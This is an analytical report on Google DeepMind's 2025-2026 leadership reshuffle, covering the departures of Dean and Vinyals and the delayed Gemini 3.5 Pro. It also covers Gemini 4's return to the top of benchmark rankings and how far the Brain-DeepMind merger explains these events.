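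Two articles in The Next Web seem to conflict because the term "co-lead" is used loosely. In August 2026, *Google named the new boss of Gemini 4* reported that both of Gemini's co-leads had quit, meaning the technical leads, Dean and Vinyals. A week later, *Google just moved its AI crown from London to California* called Kavukcuoglu the only co-lead still at Google.

Kavukcuoglu's post as chief AI architect mattered more than the label. He got it in June 2025, according to Stan Ventures, a marketing company that is not a strong source for the date. His job was to get Gemini into Google's products faster, and he reported directly to Pichai while remaining chief technology officer under Hassabis. Since 2023, Dean had been the person working on Gemini who could go to Pichai without going through Hassabis, and now Kavukcuoglu could do so too, even though he was on Hassabis's staff.

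Over the following year Kavukcuoglu moved from London to Mountain View, and control of Gemini moved with him. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) cites an engineer at the unit who said Google had been slowly shifting reporting lines away from Hassabis for a while. Hassabis wrote in August 2026 that Gemini had been in good hands with Kavukcuoglu and "the leads" for some time. The 2023 arrangement had therefore changed a good deal before Google announced its end.

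Shazeer left for OpenAI in June 2026, less than two years after his return. In the same week John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize with Hassabis for AlphaFold, left for Anthropic.

### The changes of August 2026

On 5 August 2026, Pichai and Hassabis told staff in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Hassabis was giving up the daily running of Google DeepMind. He became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, and continued to lead Isomorphic Labs. Kavukcuoglu took over the unit as a senior vice president reporting to Pichai, without the title of chief executive. His responsibilities include Gemini's development, longer-term AI research, the Gemini app and the teams that serve outside developers.

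The same memo announced that Dean was leaving after 27 years to start a company with Sanjay Ghemawat, an engineer who had worked with him for decades. It did not mention the other two founders, Vinyals and Google Brain co-founder Quoc Le. Their company, Discovery Loop, aims to automate research, starting with machine learning. Alphabet invested in it, and Google agreed to supply the startup's computing power for the first year. Alphabet's shares fell about 5% on the day's news.

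A Google spokesperson said that Hassabis's and Dean's moves were not connected, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle*. Statements from the people involved fit this. Pichai wrote that he and Hassabis had been discussing a new role for a long time, while the founders of Discovery Loop said their idea had come together only weeks earlier. Fortune (2026) reported that Dean told The New York Times that a team outside a public company has more room for decisions that aren't in the company's purest financial interests.

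But the people who gave these explanations had reasons to be tactful, and two separate decisions can still have a common background. Gemini was in trouble that summer. The Next Web also relayed a Bloomberg column by Parmy Olson, who wrote that people close to the unit suspected Kavukcuoglu had outmanoeuvred Hassabis. Nobody has produced evidence for that suspicion. In *Google's Mind Is Now Less Deep*, Siegler wondered whether Google had released all the bad news on one day to soften it, though he said he had no inside information.

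Google does not appear to have named anyone to succeed Dean and Vinyals as overall technical lead. Kavukcuoglu has overall charge of Gemini, and he said in September that Gemini 4 was close to release, according to The Information's *Google Nears Release of Flagship Gemini 4 AI Model*. In December, *从研究实验室到AI产品工厂，DeepMind正在改变谷歌* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, still described him as the person in charge.

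The new structure has the single line of command that Pichai avoided in 2023. Kavukcuoglu runs both the organization and the model, and no chief scientist reporting separately to Pichai directs the technical work. Google's headquarters has also gained control. The Business Times' *Race to regain AI model supremacy* (2026), a Reuters report based on interviews with seven people, described the changes as a further loss of autonomy for the unit and said some of its teams were moving into the parent company. A Google spokesperson told Nolan that the unit would keep separate leadership and research autonomy.

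### What went well

Gemini's leaders have no doubt that the merger worked. In the May 2026 interview, Kavukcuoglu called Gemini "truly the fruit of that collaboration", and Vinyals said it had become the core of Google's AI work. He was most surprised that each new version of Flash, the smaller and faster model, beat the previous generation's larger Pro model, partly because of distillation. All four speakers were judging their own work at a launch event.

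Results from outside the company give better support. In November 2025 Google released Gemini 3, which outperformed all its rivals, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red", as Google had done over ChatGPT three years earlier. Sebastian Mallaby, Hassabis's biographer, told Axios that the big surprise was how effectively "Google plus Demis counterpunched". In February 2026 an updated version, Gemini 3.1 Pro, ranked first on the index of overall ability kept by the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026).

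The merger's third aim was a competitive model. Gemini 3 meets that aim more clearly than anything Google released in 2023, but it came two and a half years after the merger.

The Gemini app, which started out as Bard, had more than 950 million monthly users by August 2026. That is weaker evidence about the model than developer use, because Google can promote the app to people who already use its search engine and Android phones, and developers can switch models more easily. *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking* (Kan, Brookhart and colleagues, 2026), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that developers' use of Gemini through Google's own programming interface grew 60% in the first quarter of 2026 and a slower but still substantial 38% in the second.

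### The missing flagship

In May 2026 Google presented Gemini 3.5 Pro and promised to release it in June. Google missed that date and another in mid-July. In internal tests, the flagship had trailed competitors in areas such as coding, according to the Reuters report. Kan and colleagues wrote on 7 August that Google had silently cancelled the model, while a Google spokesperson told Nolan it was still in testing. It had not appeared by early September, when Fortune (2026) reported that Google's best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, ranked tenth on Artificial Analysis's index. Google's teams could still ship quickly, having released four Flash models in 106 days, but they had trouble with the large model.

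Three current employees and a former one described the problem to Nolan. An engineer dated it to the summer of 2025, when Google was focused on protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat. Rivals were working on coding and on agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves. "By the time you realize something like that", the engineer said, months have passed, and then it "becomes political". The engineer also described working 60-hour weeks for a long time and said people were burning out.

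Four people can't speak for a unit of several thousand, but others back them up on coding. Artificial Analysis's co-founder, Micah Hill-Smith, said Google's models lagged significantly in tests of coding agents, and Google's spokesperson conceded that the company needed to improve. The complaints about Hassabis are harder to assess. One engineer had never seen him walk around the Gemini team's office area, but Hassabis was based in London, and the spokesperson said he regularly visited Mountain View.

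Slow decision-making is a more serious criticism of the merger, because Hassabis had justified the merger as a way to move faster and simplify decisions. According to 凤凰网's summary, Reuters's sources said disagreements among the research leaders and slow internal procedures had delayed releases. Siegler complained of "a dozen AI coding projects" at Google. He didn't mean this as an exact count, but if it was roughly right, Google had again split up its efforts, this time on coding, where it was furthest behind.

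### The verdict of August 2026

Two days after the leadership change, Kan and colleagues wrote that Google DeepMind was "no longer a frontier lab", meaning that it was no longer among the few labs building the most capable models. They put its chances of reaching the top again at zero. They considered the best counterargument, that a new team might do better than one that was clearly failing, but decided that the real problem was a slow, bureaucratic and timid culture that a few departures would not change. One of the four writers, Dylan Patel, had co-written *Google Gemini Eats The World* in 2023.

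The forecast proved wrong within twelve weeks. On 30 September, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported that the first of Google's new large models had matched OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, putting Google back among the top three labs. On 28 October, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked that model's successor, Gemini 4 Carbon, first.

| Date in 2026 | Google's best model | Standing on Artificial Analysis's index |
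|---|---|---|
| February | Gemini 3.1 Pro | First |
| Early September | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Tenth |
| 30 September | Gemini 4 Argon | Level with GPT-6 Astra |
| 28 October | Gemini 4 Carbon | First |

Carbon led narrowly, scoring 59 against 58 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 57 for GPT-6 Astra, according to 凤凰网's *Gemini 4 Carbon正式发布，哈基米重回世界第一* (2026). It came first in four of the index's nine tests, but not in coding. On a separate index of coding agents it came second, three points behind Claude Opus 5.5. Artificial Analysis singled out this result because Google had historically done badly there. In November Google released Gemini 4 Neon, which was slightly better than Carbon and cost about 17% less per task.

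Kan and colleagues could still point out that few people could use Argon or Carbon at launch, because Google gave both to selected users first. Carbon went to a small number of cybersecurity defenders. Techzine's *Google departures spell trouble for Gemini* had already complained in August that no leading Google model had reached general availability since Gemini 2.5 Pro in mid-2025. That is a fair criticism of Google's products, but Google was able to build a leading model, which is what SemiAnalysis's claim was about.

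Neither set of leaders can take all the credit for the recovery. Google said it was already training Gemini 4 before the reshuffle, and Hassabis praised its progress in his memo of 5 August, so much of the work probably dates from the time of Dean and Vinyals. Kavukcuoglu had also been running Gemini for months by then, so the release of Carbon twelve weeks after his promotion doesn't show that the new structure is better, only that the old one had not ruined Google's ability to build such models.

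### What the merger can and cannot explain

The merger gave Gemini the compute that two rival labs would otherwise have split, which was Dean's original argument for it. But the merger could not determine how much compute Google would set aside for its own models. Vinyals recalled that when he told Dean at Google Brain that they had run out of processors, Dean would change a number on an internal website and double their capacity. Dean joked in the same conversation that exponential growth had ended those "superuser powers".

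By 2026 the competition for chips was between Gemini and Google Cloud, which rents and sells computing power to other companies, including Gemini's rivals. Kan and colleagues estimated that more than a fifth of the Google-designed AI chips shipped between the third quarter of 2026 and the end of 2027 would go directly to Anthropic. They thought Google Cloud's chief executive, Thomas Kurian, had won the struggle. Carbon's success makes it doubtful that a chip shortage was as crippling as they believed, but Reuters's sources also named a shortage among the causes of delay. According to 凤凰网, the Financial Times reported in November that Kavukcuoglu's position as chief AI architect helps him settle these disputes. If so, he owes that advantage to his company-wide post, since merging the two labs would not have given it to him.

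Google's wealth also accounts for some of the success. Axios noted that the company was borrowing proportionally less for its AI expansion than the other large cloud companies, because its existing businesses bring in so much cash. If the two labs had stayed separate, they would have had the same rich owner, but they would still have had to share its chips.

Most of the departures have explanations that don't involve the merger. Nolan's sources mentioned aggressive recruiting by competitors, frustration at falling behind, and the chance to become rich by joining a lab before it went public. Some people objected to Google's military work. Alex Turner, a safety researcher, resigned in June over an agreement that let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks. The loss of independence did upset many staff in London. The merger contributed to that loss, but Google had been reducing DeepMind's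 autonomy since buying it in 2014.

Google fell from first place in February to tenth in September partly because Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and the Chinese labs released improved models in between. No reorganization at Google could have prevented those releases.

The merger does help explain why one misjudgement about coding did so much damage. With a single flagship, Google had no second large model to release when Gemini 3.5 Pro stalled, and a wrong priority set at the top affected the whole effort. Two labs might have made different bets, though each would have had less compute. Gemini 3 supports Dean's case for concentrating on one model, but that choice also left Google without a competitive flagship for several months in the summer of 2026.
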